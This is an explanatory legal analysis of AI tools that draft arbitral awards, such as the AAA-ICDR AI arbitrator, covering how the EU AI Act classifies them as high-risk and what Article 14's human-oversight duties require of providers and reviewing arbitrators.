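# Human oversight of AI in arbitration: what the EU AI Act requires and whether reviewers catch errors

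## How AI enters an arbitrator's work and what the reviewer must catch

Arbitration is a private way of settling a legal dispute. Two parties agree, usually in a contract clause written before any dispute arises, that an arbitrator will decide their disputes instead of a court. Larger cases often go to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Each side submits its arguments and evidence, and there may be a hearing. The arbitrator then writes an award, a binding decision that courts enforce much as they enforce a court judgment.

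AI systems now search the case file, summarise each side's case and, in a few programmes, write the first draft of the award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. The European Union's AI Act classes some of these tools as high-risk and requires human oversight of them, meaning that people must be able to monitor the system, understand its output and depart from it. This requirement does not guarantee that the reviewer will find the system's mistakes. Missed mistakes are a greater concern in arbitration than in most fields because there is rarely anyone after the arbitrator to find them.

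### Why a mistake in an award tends to stand

A party that loses in court can usually appeal, while a party that loses an arbitration can ask a court to annul the award (set it aside). The grounds for annulment mostly concern how the arbitrator ran the case. They include denying one side a proper chance to present its arguments, bias, deciding an issue nobody had referred to the arbitrator, and making an award that offends public policy. Misinterpreting the contract is not normally a ground. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered only whether the arbitrator had interpreted the parties' contract, not whether he had interpreted it correctly. England allows appeals on points of English law with the parties' agreement or the court's permission, but parties can exclude these appeals in advance, and agreeing to the rules of several large arbitration institutions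 has that effect.

People who agree to arbitrate want a final decision, and a full appeal would make the arbitration an expensive first stage of the dispute. This finality means that an error nobody notices before the award is signed will probably stay in it.

When AI writes the first draft of an award's reasoning or outcome, the losing party gains some new arguments against the award. Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, writing in Law360 (2025), expect challenges to focus on disclosure, due process and whether the human exercised independent judgment. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) adds that a party might argue that such an award was not really "made by arbitrators" under the New York Convention, the treaty through which courts enforce foreign awards. A court in Quebec has already annulled one award over the use of AI. But these arguments are about how the arbitrator reached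 the decision, so they do little for a party who can show only that the draft was wrong and that a conscientious arbitrator missed the error.

### From search to a full draft

An arbitrator can use AI for a small part of the work or for nearly all of it. In the most limited use, software searches the exhibits or a legal database and returns passages that match a query. With more extensive use, it summarises claims, builds a timeline and lists the points in dispute. Some systems go further and propose an outcome, and others write the whole award, including the reasons.

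The kind of error depends on what the AI is used for. If a search misses a document, the arbitrator reasons soundly but from an incomplete file. A bad summary can also misstate what the document contains. When the AI proposes an outcome, the arbitrator may see that answer before forming their own. A full draft can repeat all the earlier errors and add new ones, in polished prose that reads as if a colleague wrote it.

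At least two institutions now work at the far end of this range. One is the American Arbitration Association, a US not-for-profit known together with its international division as the AAA-ICDR. The other is ADR Chambers in Canada, which launched aiADR, a platform for small claims, in August 2026 (ADR Chambers, 2026). The aiADR software makes findings of law and fact and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator then reviews the award to confirm that its reasoning is sound. The AAA-ICDR's tool is older and much better documented.

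### The AAA-ICDR AI arbitrator

The AAA-ICDR launched its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) points out that the documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable.

Both parties must opt in to the American Arbitration Association's AI-led process. A contract clause that merely names the association's ordinary rules does not count as consent, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. If the respondent refuses, the case goes to traditional arbitration. Under the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), parties who opt in agree to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews, validates and finalises. In its public descriptions, the association puts the AI's role more mildly,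 saying that the tool does not decide cases on its own.

The claimant files and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to answer. Three more rounds of ten business days each follow, for the claimant's submission, the respondent's submission and the claimant's reply. Neither the software nor the arbitrator may consider anything outside those submissions. The software picks its own reviewer, a human arbitrator from the institution's roster, but a party can have the arbitrator replaced by objecting on grounds such as bias.

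The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the product page, describes what happens to the material:

1. The software summarises each party's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the party confirms or corrects the result.
2. It produces summaries of the whole case, with the positions, the key issues and a timeline. The parties comment on these, and their comments go to the arbitrator.
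3. It prepares summaries of the key issues, which the arbitrator reviews and edits.
4. It generates an analysis of each issue, on which the arbitrator can give feedback.
5. It drafts a proposed award. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, then signs.

The American Arbitration Association (2025), in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, called the parties the "first level of human oversight". That is a fair description for the summaries, since nobody is better placed than a party to notice that the AI has misstated its case. But the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch errors in the reasoning after the second step.

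Parties also vary in how well they can check an AI summary. The American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter* reports that smaller companies and people without a lawyer account for nearly 40% of the association's commercial and construction cases, and someone who has never read a pleading may not notice what a summary has left out. Some respondents file nothing, and the case proceeds anyway. The association's January update, *AI Arbitrator* (2026), describes a workflow that flags the resulting gaps for the arbitrator. The flag is useful for showing that a party is absent, but the arbitrator still lacks the corrections that party would have made.

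Akin Gump reports that the system was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards, while Bates and Torres-Fowler report about 1,400 documents-only cases. Experts then labelled examples to refine the system, and arbitrators from the institution's construction panel tested it during development.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) claims that its AI Arbitrator resolves disputes 20–25% faster and cuts costs by 35–45%. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated October 2025, before the launch, attributes the speed figure to "early testing". Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued an award as of March 2026, so the claimed savings come from testing, not decided cases. The speed figure also fits poorly with another AAA projection, reported by Akin Gump, that an award would take 30 to 45 days where a comparable case would take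 60 to 75. That would be a cut of 40–50%, roughly double the 20–25% claimed.

The tool has nevertheless been extended to more types of case during 2026. In mid-May Quinn Emanuel still described it as limited to construction, but the product page now lists documents-only commercial cases as well. The institution has also introduced a Resolution Simulator, which generates a non-binding outcome from one party's submission. A mistake in that outcome may mislead a party about its prospects.

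The institution's rules, FAQs, launch announcement and product page give no figure for how often its arbitrators change a draft, and none appears to be public elsewhere. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* observes that the institution had also published no firm guidance on how closely the human must review the submissions and the award, beyond the assurance that an experienced arbitrator validates the output for "logic, fairness, and legal soundness".

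### What can be wrong in a draft

In a hypothetical case, a roofing subcontractor claims $96,000, of which $70,000 is still owed on the contract price and $26,000 is for extra work. The main contractor replies that it never gave the written approval that the contract required for the extra work. It also wants to deduct $18,000 for twelve days of delay at $1,500 a day. An AI system drafts an award.

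The draft might cite a court decision that does not exist. Invented content that an AI system presents as real is called a hallucination, and an invented precedent is the best-known kind. To find it, the arbitrator has to look up every authority in a legal database and read the relevant passage, since a real case can be cited for something it never held. The AAA-ICDR's procedure offers a partial shortcut, because an authority that neither side filed is immediately suspicious. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* also describes technical precautions, including retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches source texts and writes from them. Neither the shortcut nor these precautions help if a party used a chatbot and filed the invented case itself.

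The draft might also get a fact wrong. For example, it might count thirty days of delay because it overlooks exhibit 14, in which the contractor extended the deadline by eighteen days. The institution says its drafts cite the record. These citations make it quick to check a statement that something happened, but they help much less when the statement is that something did not happen. If the draft finds no evidence of written approval for the extra work, the arbitrator has no exhibit to open and has to search the file for any email that would prove the draft wrong.

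A sum can be wrong because of bad arithmetic or a wrong input. The arbitrator redoes the calculation from the contract and invoices, not the draft's figures, and checks that nothing has been counted twice or left out. This is also the only kind of error with a remedy after signature. Under the November 2025 rules, a party has ten business days to request correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator "cannot revisit or change decisions made on the claims". It is doubtful that this procedure would cover a total of $45,000 for thirty days at $1,500, where the multiplication is right but the input is wrong.

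Reading a draft does not reveal which arguments it omits. Suppose the subcontractor argued that the contractor waived the writing requirement by paying for earlier extras it had approved only by telephone, and the draft never mentions this. A reviewer who checks the draft sentence by sentence will find every sentence correct. The only dependable way to catch the omission is to list the arguments from the submissions first, then check whether the draft answers each one.

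A draft that applies the wrong legal test may also state every fact accurately. For example, it might apply a test of whether the contractor knew about the extra work, when the test under the governing law is whether the contractor's conduct amounted to a waiver. To notice the error, an arbitrator has to know the law already or research it independently of the draft. The briefs help when the parties disagree about the test, but not when both have it wrong.

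Slanted weighing is the hardest of the six to catch. A draft might prefer the contractor's site diary to the subcontractor's emails, for reasons that sound sensible. Another arbitrator might have done the same, but the preference could come from the training data. Omer Er, one of the practitioners in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator For Construction*, warns that past awards carry the biases of the people who wrote them, and that a system trained on them may suppress novel arguments. Courts also never reviewed most of those awards on the merits. An arbitrator can guard against a slant in one case by weighing the evidence before opening the draft, or by trying to write the best case for the losing party. An individual reviewer cannot detect a slant that runs across hundreds of awards, but the institution could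 look for one by comparing drafts.

### From noticing to correcting

Discussions of human review tend to use one word, "override" (the reviewer's decision to reject or change the system's output), for four separate tasks. An arbitrator can fail at any of them.

First the arbitrator has to notice that something may be wrong, for example that thirty days of delay looks like a lot for a roof. Then they have to judge whether it is an error. Exhibit 14 extends the deadline, but perhaps the contractor argued that the extension was conditional, and the draft adopts that position without stating it. An unusual finding may also be right. Er describes the arbitrator's task as moving from deciding afresh to critically assessing machine-generated reasoning, and Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators could become reviewers of algorithmic output instead of independent adjudicators.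 Their concern matters most at this second step, because it is hard to tell a mistake from a defensible opinion without having an opinion of one's own.

Next come the authority and the time to act. Authority is not the difficulty at the AAA-ICDR, whose arbitrators may rewrite any part of the draft. Time could be. The November 2025 rules make the award due five business days after the parties' feedback stage ends, with extensions only in unusual and exceptional circumstances, and steps three to five of the workflow all fall within that period. An arbitrator appointed early could read the submissions as they arrive, but Mondaq's account places the appointment after the feedback stage, which would leave five days for the whole file. The $2,500 fee, moreover, covers both the institution's administration and the arbitrator's pay, so it cannot buy many hours. (These terms may have changed: the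 American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) took effect on 18 February.)

Finally, the arbitrator has to correct the error. Changing the delay from thirty days to twelve raises the subcontractor's net recovery from $51,000 to $78,000, assuming that the claims otherwise succeed. It may also change who should bear the costs. The arbitrator then needs to rewrite any paragraph that relied on the longer delay, or the award will contradict itself.

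This is also why a count of overrides, if the AAA-ICDR ever published one, would be weaker evidence than it seems of whether arbitrators catch errors. Two groups of arbitrators could each review the same 100 drafts, ten of them seriously wrong, and each change ten. The first group corrects all ten wrong drafts. The second corrects only two of them and makes eight wrongful overrides, replacing a correct outcome with an incorrect one. Both groups have an override rate of 10%, but their detection rates, the share of wrong drafts they recognised as wrong, are 100% and 20%. The first group issues no bad awards, while the second issues 16, six more than if it had signed every draft unread.

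## Which arbitration tools the EU AI Act covers and who is responsible

The AI Act sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. It bans a few uses and leaves most software unregulated. High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that make them and the people who use them have to meet the Act's heaviest requirements, including human oversight. An arbitrator who relies on a tool outside this class has no such duty under the Act.

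A tool for arbitrators is high-risk if its provider intends it for certain kinds of legal work, the proceedings end in a binding outcome, and none of four exceptions applies.

### The classification test

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses of stand-alone software. Point 8(a) covers AI systems whose purpose is to help judges with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with working out how that law applies to the case before them. It also covers systems intended for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution" (ADR), the general term for settling disputes outside court.

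For two years, alternative dispute resolution (ADR) in the EU AI Act probably included arbitration, but this was not certain. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, list arbitration as the first example of ADR. Maxi Scherer, president of the London Court of International Arbitration, concludes in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) that this removes the doubt.

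The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A vendor that advertises a tool for drafting awards could hardly change the tool's intended purpose by disclaiming that use in the manual.

The requirement of a binding outcome comes from Recital 61, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. An AI system used in ADR is high-risk when the outcome has "legal effects for the parties". An arbitral award has such effects. Mediation usually does not, because the parties can refuse a settlement, although EU law lets them make a mediated agreement enforceable. The European Commission adds that the outcome need only bind one side, as in consumer schemes that bind only the trader. The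 AAA-ICDR's Resolution Simulator would not be high-risk, because its outcome is non-binding.

The same recital states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". These words alone probably would not stop an institution from issuing awards with no human decision-maker, because they concern judges, a recital does not create a prohibition by itself, and a high-risk system is by definition one that the Act permits. National arbitration law is more likely to prevent this.

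A tool that meets both conditions can still escape through Article 6(3), which exempts systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that the tool does one of these things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting exhibits into folders or finding duplicates.
- It improves work that a human has already finished, for example by polishing the language.
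- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or linking documents.

The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. It considers that software that labels documents as more or less useful does more than a narrow procedural task, and that software that makes a recommendation on the case does more than prepare for the decision. A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any exception, so a tool that used personal data to rate a witness's reliability would probably remain high-risk. Providers assess for themselves whether an exception applies, which is a weakness because a vendor has an incentive to call its tool preparatory to avoid the paperwork.

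### Four tools under the draft guidelines

The Commission's worked examples are about courts, but in paragraph 434 it invites readers to apply them to ADR. Scherer, on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, considers the analogy justified but cautions that examples about judges may not capture everything particular to arbitration.

The European Commission places tools that transcribe recordings of hearings outside point 8(a), even if they also separate the speakers, correct legal terms and find the moment when a topic came up. The Commission accepts that a transcript may become part of the evidence and that mistakes in it may affect people's rights, but classification depends on the tool's purpose, not on how much damage a mistake could do. A transcription tool could fall under point 8(a) if it also summarised the testimony or picked out the key arguments.

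A case-law search engine is usually not high-risk either. The Commission generally doesn't count document retrieval as legal research under point 8(a). It places one example under that point, a public database with natural-language search and summaries of published decisions, but exempts it as a narrow procedural tool. The classification depends on whether the software chooses authorities by analysing the facts of the case. In the roofing dispute, an arbitrator who types "waiver of written approval" is using a search engine. If the arbitrator instead pastes in the subcontractor's whole submission and receives the precedents that fit it, they may be using a high-risk system, possibly through the same search box.

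Many legal research products will be hard to classify because the class depends on the use the provider intends, not on what one user types. EAPIL's *Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira on the EU AI Act and Arbitration* (2025) treats proofreading as clearly outside the class and core decision-making as clearly inside. Research tools fall between the two, and Scherer still sees a grey area there after the draft guidelines.

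A tool that suggests how precedents apply to the facts is high-risk, even if it does not recommend who should win. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example and says no exception applies, because such a tool assists with the central task of judging.

Of the four tools, one that drafts the award is the most clearly high-risk. It interprets the facts and the law and applies the law to the facts, and the Commission allows no exception even for draft decisions in small claims that rely on structured data and templates. The provider cannot avoid this classification by dividing the system into modules, because the Commission looks at what the parts do together. A tool that only arranged the evidence into a chronology would fall outside point 8(a). But the timeline in the AAA-ICDR's workflow feeds an analysis and then a draft award, so if the Act applied, the whole workflow would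 probably be high-risk.

The treatment of chronologies is hard to reconcile with how errors arise. A timeline that left out exhibit 14 could lead an arbitrator to the same wrong figure of thirty days' delay as a faulty draft would. If the arbitrator used only the timeline and wrote the award personally, the Act would impose no oversight duty for the timeline.

### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

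An arbitrator's review of every draft does not exempt a drafting tool from the high-risk class, according to the European Commission (paragraphs 70 and 71). Review does not change what the tool is for, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also exempt them. Human involvement is relevant only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory, or that the system merely improves work a person has finished.

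The Commission does exempt one tool that could help with review. After a judge has drafted a decision, software may compare the draft with the case file and list factual questions the draft leaves unaddressed, provided that it does not suggest the answers. In the roofing dispute, it might flag that the draft never mentions the contractor's telephone approvals. But the exemption is for improving completed human work, which does not exist if an AI system wrote the draft. A checker built into the drafting system might also count as part of that system.

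The 2025 amendments to the EU directive on consumer ADR require that parties know when automation plays a part in the decision, and give them a right to request human review of the outcome. That right applies alongside the AI Act and also covers software too simple to count as AI.

### "And" or "or"

The draft's part on ADR (paragraphs 424 to 434) is inconsistent. In paragraph 425, a system is high-risk if its purpose is to assist in researching and interpreting the facts and the law "and" in applying the law to the facts, but paragraph 434 joins these two tasks with "or".

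The difference would matter for a tool that does only one of them, such as a program that reads the parties' briefs and explains what the governing law requires for a waiver, but never considers whether the contractor's conduct met the standard. That program would be high-risk under "or", subject to the exceptions, but not under "and", even though its account of the law would decide much of the case if the arbitrator accepted it.

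The "and" in paragraph 425 is better read as "or". The European Commission also uses "and" when it introduces the rule for courts in paragraph 407, following the wording of the Act, but it then explains in paragraphs 417 and 418 that the two kinds of assistance are alternatives. It wants ADR to have the same level of protection as courts, so the "and" in paragraph 425 seems to be copied from the Act rather than intended as a narrower test for arbitrators. A provider with a borderline product could still cite it to argue for the narrower test, which the Commission could prevent by changing "and" to "or".

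The Commission can still change the draft guidelines. It expects to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to DIS (2026), the German Arbitration Institute, and none appears to have come out by October. The final guidelines will not bind anyone, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the national authorities responsible for enforcement are expected to follow them.

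### Provider and deployer

The Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity.

The provider has most of the duties. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a provider must manage the system's risks, prepare detailed technical documentation, check and declare that the system meets the requirements, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. A deployer must manage the risks of using the system, for instance by assigning competent people to oversee it and telling those affected that AI was involved.

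When an institution builds the tool, it is the provider and the arbitrator who adopts the output is the deployer. Appleton (2026), an arbitration practitioner and professor at New York Law School, divides the roles this way for the AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator in a letter to the Commission. His division fits the final stage well but the earlier stages less well, because the system summarises the case and collects the parties' comments before an arbitrator takes over. During those earlier stages, the institution is most likely the one using the software under its own authority. The Act's definitions allow a provider to put a system into service for its own use, so an institution that runs such a workflow may be both provider and deployer.

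When an arbitrator buys a specialised tool, the vendor is usually the provider and the arbitrator is the deployer. Scherer reached this conclusion about arbitrators in 2024, and she finds nothing in the draft guidelines that changes it. However, an institution that puts its own name on a vendor's high-risk system becomes a provider, as does anyone who substantially modifies such a system.

Responsibility is less clear when an arbitrator asks a general chatbot to draft an award. The chatbot was not a high-risk system beforehand, because its developer did not sell it for deciding arbitrations. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can itself become the provider under Article 25(1)(c). On that reading, an individual arbitrator would be responsible for the technical documentation of a model they did not build and cannot inspect.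 Appleton agrees that a general assistant becomes high-risk once someone relies on it to adjudicate, but he treats the arbitrator as a deployer.

The disagreement is about whether typing a prompt changes a system's intended purpose under Article 25(1)(c). Either answer causes problems. If it does, few arbitrators could comply, and the provision would in effect ban drafting awards with ordinary chatbots. If it does not, the chatbot stays outside the high-risk class, and arbitrators who use the least specialised tools have the fewest duties. The Commission leans towards the second answer for courts, writing that the circumstances of use are not decisive for classification. An arbitrator who wants legal certainty would do better to buy a tool whose vendor has accepted the role of provider.

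Point 8(a) does not cover the parties' lawyers or party-appointed experts, because they do not act on behalf of the decision-maker. On Scherer's reading, it does cover experts appointed by the tribunal, since the European Commission treats court-appointed experts as acting for the court when they prepare a report on its instructions.

### Whether institutions should carry the duties

The Commission listed commercial arbitration institutions among its examples of ADR bodies. Sixteen institutions objected on 23 July 2026 in their *Joint submission of international arbitration institutions* (2026). The signatories include the International Chamber of Commerce, the London Court of International Arbitration, the SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm and the AAA's international division.

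Their main point is that arbitrators, not institutions, decide the merits of a case. An institution receives the request for arbitration, helps form the tribunal and manages the costs. They argue that treating the institution as the ADR body may put the duties on the wrong actor. They add that the Commission leaves court administration outside point 8(a), and that institutions do much the same work for arbitrators.

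The institutions therefore ask the Commission to clarify that the high-risk class covers AI used by a tribunal, or on its behalf, in deciding the dispute, but not AI that an institution uses for administrative services. They also want the description of investment disputes as "between businesses" corrected, because the respondent is typically a state.

Appleton supports relief for purely administrative work, but in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *AI in Arbitration* (2026) he worries about exempting institutions as such. If institutions were exempt on the grounds that they only administer, an institution that builds a system to draft awards could claim the exemption too. He would assign duties by what an actor does with the AI, not by whether it is an institution or a tribunal. He cites Rémy Gerbay's study of more than forty arbitral institutions, which found that some of their acts determine outcomes.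 Gerbay drew conclusions about due process from this finding, and Appleton extends it to the AI Act.

The two positions overlap, because the institutions' request also depends partly on what a system does. A system that drafts an award for an arbitrator is used on the tribunal's behalf, whoever built it, so the institutions' wording would still cover the AAA-ICDR's tool. Appleton's argument is useful because it covers an institution's duties as a provider, which the institutions do not discuss.

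The two approaches could give different results for institutional work that touches the merits. The International Chamber of Commerce, for example, scrutinises draft awards before the arbitrators sign them and may draw the tribunal's attention to points of substance. Software that helped with this scrutiny could influence an award even though the institution does not decide the case. An exemption based on status would exempt that software, while Appleton's approach would probably cover it. His approach also fits better with point 8(a), which depends on what a system is for.

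### Arbitrations outside the EU

The Act can apply to people who have never worked in the EU. According to Osborne Clarke, Article 2 covers providers based anywhere that put systems on the EU market, and deployers established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

Applying this to arbitration is difficult because an arbitration has links to several places. The parties choose a legal seat, whose courts supervise the case, but the arbitrators may live in other countries and the hearing may take place online. On the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, Scherer asks whether the relevant place is the seat or the arbitrator's home, and whether it is enough that one party is in the EU or that the winner might enforce the award against assets there. The draft guidelines do not answer these questions.

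Appleton proposes that an arbitrator's own place of establishment or habitual residence should count in deciding whether the Act applies, because the seat is a legal construct and doesn't determine where arbitrators use software. An arbitrator living in Paris would then be covered even in a case seated in New York. If only one member of a three-person tribunal were based in the EU, for example in Vienna, that member would be covered automatically, and the other two would be covered only if the output was used in the EU.

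For output, Appleton would ask whether the AI materially shaped reasoning that someone then relies on or enforces in the EU. This is a sensible description of use, but it gives arbitrators little warning. Under the New York Convention, a winner can seek enforcement in most countries, often wherever the loser turns out to have money. Two American companies might arbitrate a construction dispute in Chicago before an American arbitrator, and the loser's only reachable bank account might be in Frankfurt. If enforcement there is enough, the arbitrator would learn only after signing the award that the Act applied. A test based on what the arbitrator could foresee when using the system would avoid this, but neither the Act nor the draft guidelines provide one for arbitration.

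### When the duties begin

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The legislators explained that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. For systems listed in Annex III, including those for arbitration, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the amended Article 113 as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

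If a provider follows the standards, its system is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Some tools may stay outside the rules for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments also clarify the grace period in Article 111(2). A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A drafting tool launched in the EU in mid-2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk requirements for some time, but AI products change often, so the exemption may not last.

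No arbitrator has yet had to comply with the Act's oversight requirement, so no authority has enforced it in an arbitration. The earliest records of compliance will date from December 2027.

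## What Article 14 requires of the tool and of the reviewer

Article 14 is the AI Act's provision on human oversight, and most of its duties fall on the company that builds the system. It offers an arbitrator very little guidance on how to review a draft award. Article 26 sets out the duties of the person using the system and covers oversight in one sentence.

### How the provider must build the tool

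Paragraph 1 of *Article 14* (European Commission, text as amended to July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including the interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. A drafting tool that delivered each award as an uneditable file with no links to the exhibits would fail this requirement.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This wording fits a surgical robot better than a roofing dispute. In arbitration, the right at stake would usually be the right to a fair hearing, and a draft that never mentions the subcontractor's waiver argument clearly threatens it. It is less clear that a miscounted delay does, even if the error costs the subcontractor $27,000. A provider might argue that mistakes about money between two companies fall outside Article 14's purpose. But the same flaw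 can cause both problems, since a tool that miscounts the delay because it overlooks exhibit 14 has also failed to consider evidence a party filed.

Paragraph 2 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Signing a draft without reading the file is misuse, and it is easy to foresee when an arbitrator has five business days and a share of a $2,500 fee. A provider therefore has to design the tool for hurried arbitrators too.

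The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Under paragraph 3, the provider decides what the measures are and either builds them into the tool or leaves them for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider could design the tool to open exhibit 14 beside any finding about the deadline, or could instruct the arbitrator in the manual to read the submissions before opening the draft.

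Paragraph 5 is the only paragraph of Article 14 that requires anyone to check a particular output. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, unless two competent people have separately verified it. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. It does not cover legal tools, including those used in arbitration, so a sole arbitrator may oversee a drafting tool alone, and the members of a three-person tribunal need not check the draft separately.

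### What an arbitrator must be able to do

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. The provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to exercise them.

**Understand and monitor.** The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. For a drafting tool, this would include knowing whether it can read handwritten site diaries, how well it handles very long files, and which countries' law it covers. An arbitrator who knows that the tool tends to miss later changes to a schedule will look for a document like exhibit 14. Monitoring is harder because an arbitrator may see only a handful of drafts a year, too few to tell a single slip from a pattern.

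The reviewer must be able to remain aware of **automation bias**, which the Act defines as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. The Act singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as a tool that proposes awards does. A provider could try to comply with a pop-up warning, but it could also do more. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for the designers of hiring tools, including whether the tool offers several alternative outputs, whether it shows confidence scores and whether more than one person oversees each case. An arbitration tool might similarly draft one award for each side and let the arbitrator choose.

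The ability to **interpret the output correctly** matters most when the output is a score that a layperson could misread. A draft award also needs interpretation, even though it is written in the arbitrator's own professional language. A footnote to exhibit 9 may mean only that the software retrieved the exhibit, not that the exhibit supports the sentence. The reasons given in the draft may not describe how the software reached the result. A provider should explain both points, and should distinguish "the file contains no written approval" from "the search found none".

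**Disregard, override or reverse.** The overseer must be able to reject the output, or decide not to use the system at all, "in any particular situation". Arbitrators at the American Arbitration Association can already rewrite any part of a draft. Not using the system is harder, because the software has summarised the case and the parties have commented on the summaries before the arbitrator begins to edit. The parties have also agreed to an AI-led process, so if the arbitrator refused to use the tool, the loser might argue that the arbitrator had departed from the agreed procedure. Once the award is signed, the arbitrator can do very little to reverse an output.

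**Intervene or stop.** The Act mentions a "stop" button that halts the system in a safe state, which suits machinery better than text. In a drafting workflow, stopping could mean withholding a defective summary from the parties and letting a human continue the case. The button would be of little use unless the deadline were extended to give the arbitrator time to do that.

### Whether enabling oversight is enough

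All five abilities belong to the reviewer, but paragraph 4 puts the duty to enable them on the provider. Suppose the tool explains its weaknesses, warns about over-reliance, links to exhibit 14 and lets the arbitrator edit everything, and the arbitrator still signs an award that wrongly finds thirty days of delay. The provider may well have complied with paragraph 4, and the arbitrator has not breached it, because it does not require arbitrators to find errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a preprint on the law of AI oversight, reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. It concludes that the provision on automation bias anticipates over-reliance but cannot prevent it.

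A stricter reading depends on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, so somebody has to assess whether the oversight measures worked. They reject the argument that a provider has done its part once it has supplied a suitable design and instructions, even if the overseers are unaware of their bias.

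The two readings would give different results if a provider tested the tool before launch by giving arbitrators ten drafts, each with a miscounted delay, and they noticed only two of the errors. On the narrow reading the tool would pass, because the arbitrators could all have opened the exhibit. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, the provider would have evidence that oversight is not effective and would have to change the design. Their reading is more convincing, because otherwise the word "effectively" would add almost nothing. Even on their reading, one bad award would not prove a breach, because a reviewer can miss an error under a well-designed system.

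The Act also doesn't specify what detection rate would be good enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the different roles people play in running AI systems, attributes the difficulty of setting a threshold to the lack of a settled standard of "safe enough" and to the technical, individual and contextual factors that together make oversight work. A regulator could use a checklist instead, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that a checklist may be easy to satisfy without reducing the risks. The checklist would also be hard to finalize, because a regulator could always add another item, such as the longest time a person may spend on oversight without a break.

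### Instructions, competent people and explanations

Some of the information an arbitrator needs must come from the instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, the known circumstances that could lower it, and the oversight measures. Where applicable, they must also help deployers interpret the output.

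A provider can measure how often its tool cites a real case, finds the relevant exhibit or adds up correctly. It is harder to measure how often the tool decides for the right party, because two competent arbitrators may disagree. The list in Article 13 also concerns the accuracy of the system alone, so a provider could give every listed figure without disclosing how many errors arbitrators catch. The instructions go to deployers, and Article 13 gives a party deciding whether to opt in no right to see them.

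The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This was evidently written for an organisation that picks an employee. A sole arbitrator who buys a drafting tool has nobody else to assign and would have to judge their own competence. Legal experience is clearly relevant, but the training requirement suggests that it is not enough, and an arbitrator with thirty years in construction law may never have seen a hallucinated exhibit reference.

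"Support" could become the most useful word in the sentence because, if it includes enough time to review, an institution that acts as deployer for part of the workflow would find it hard to defend a deadline that leaves no time for checking. However, Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum review time.

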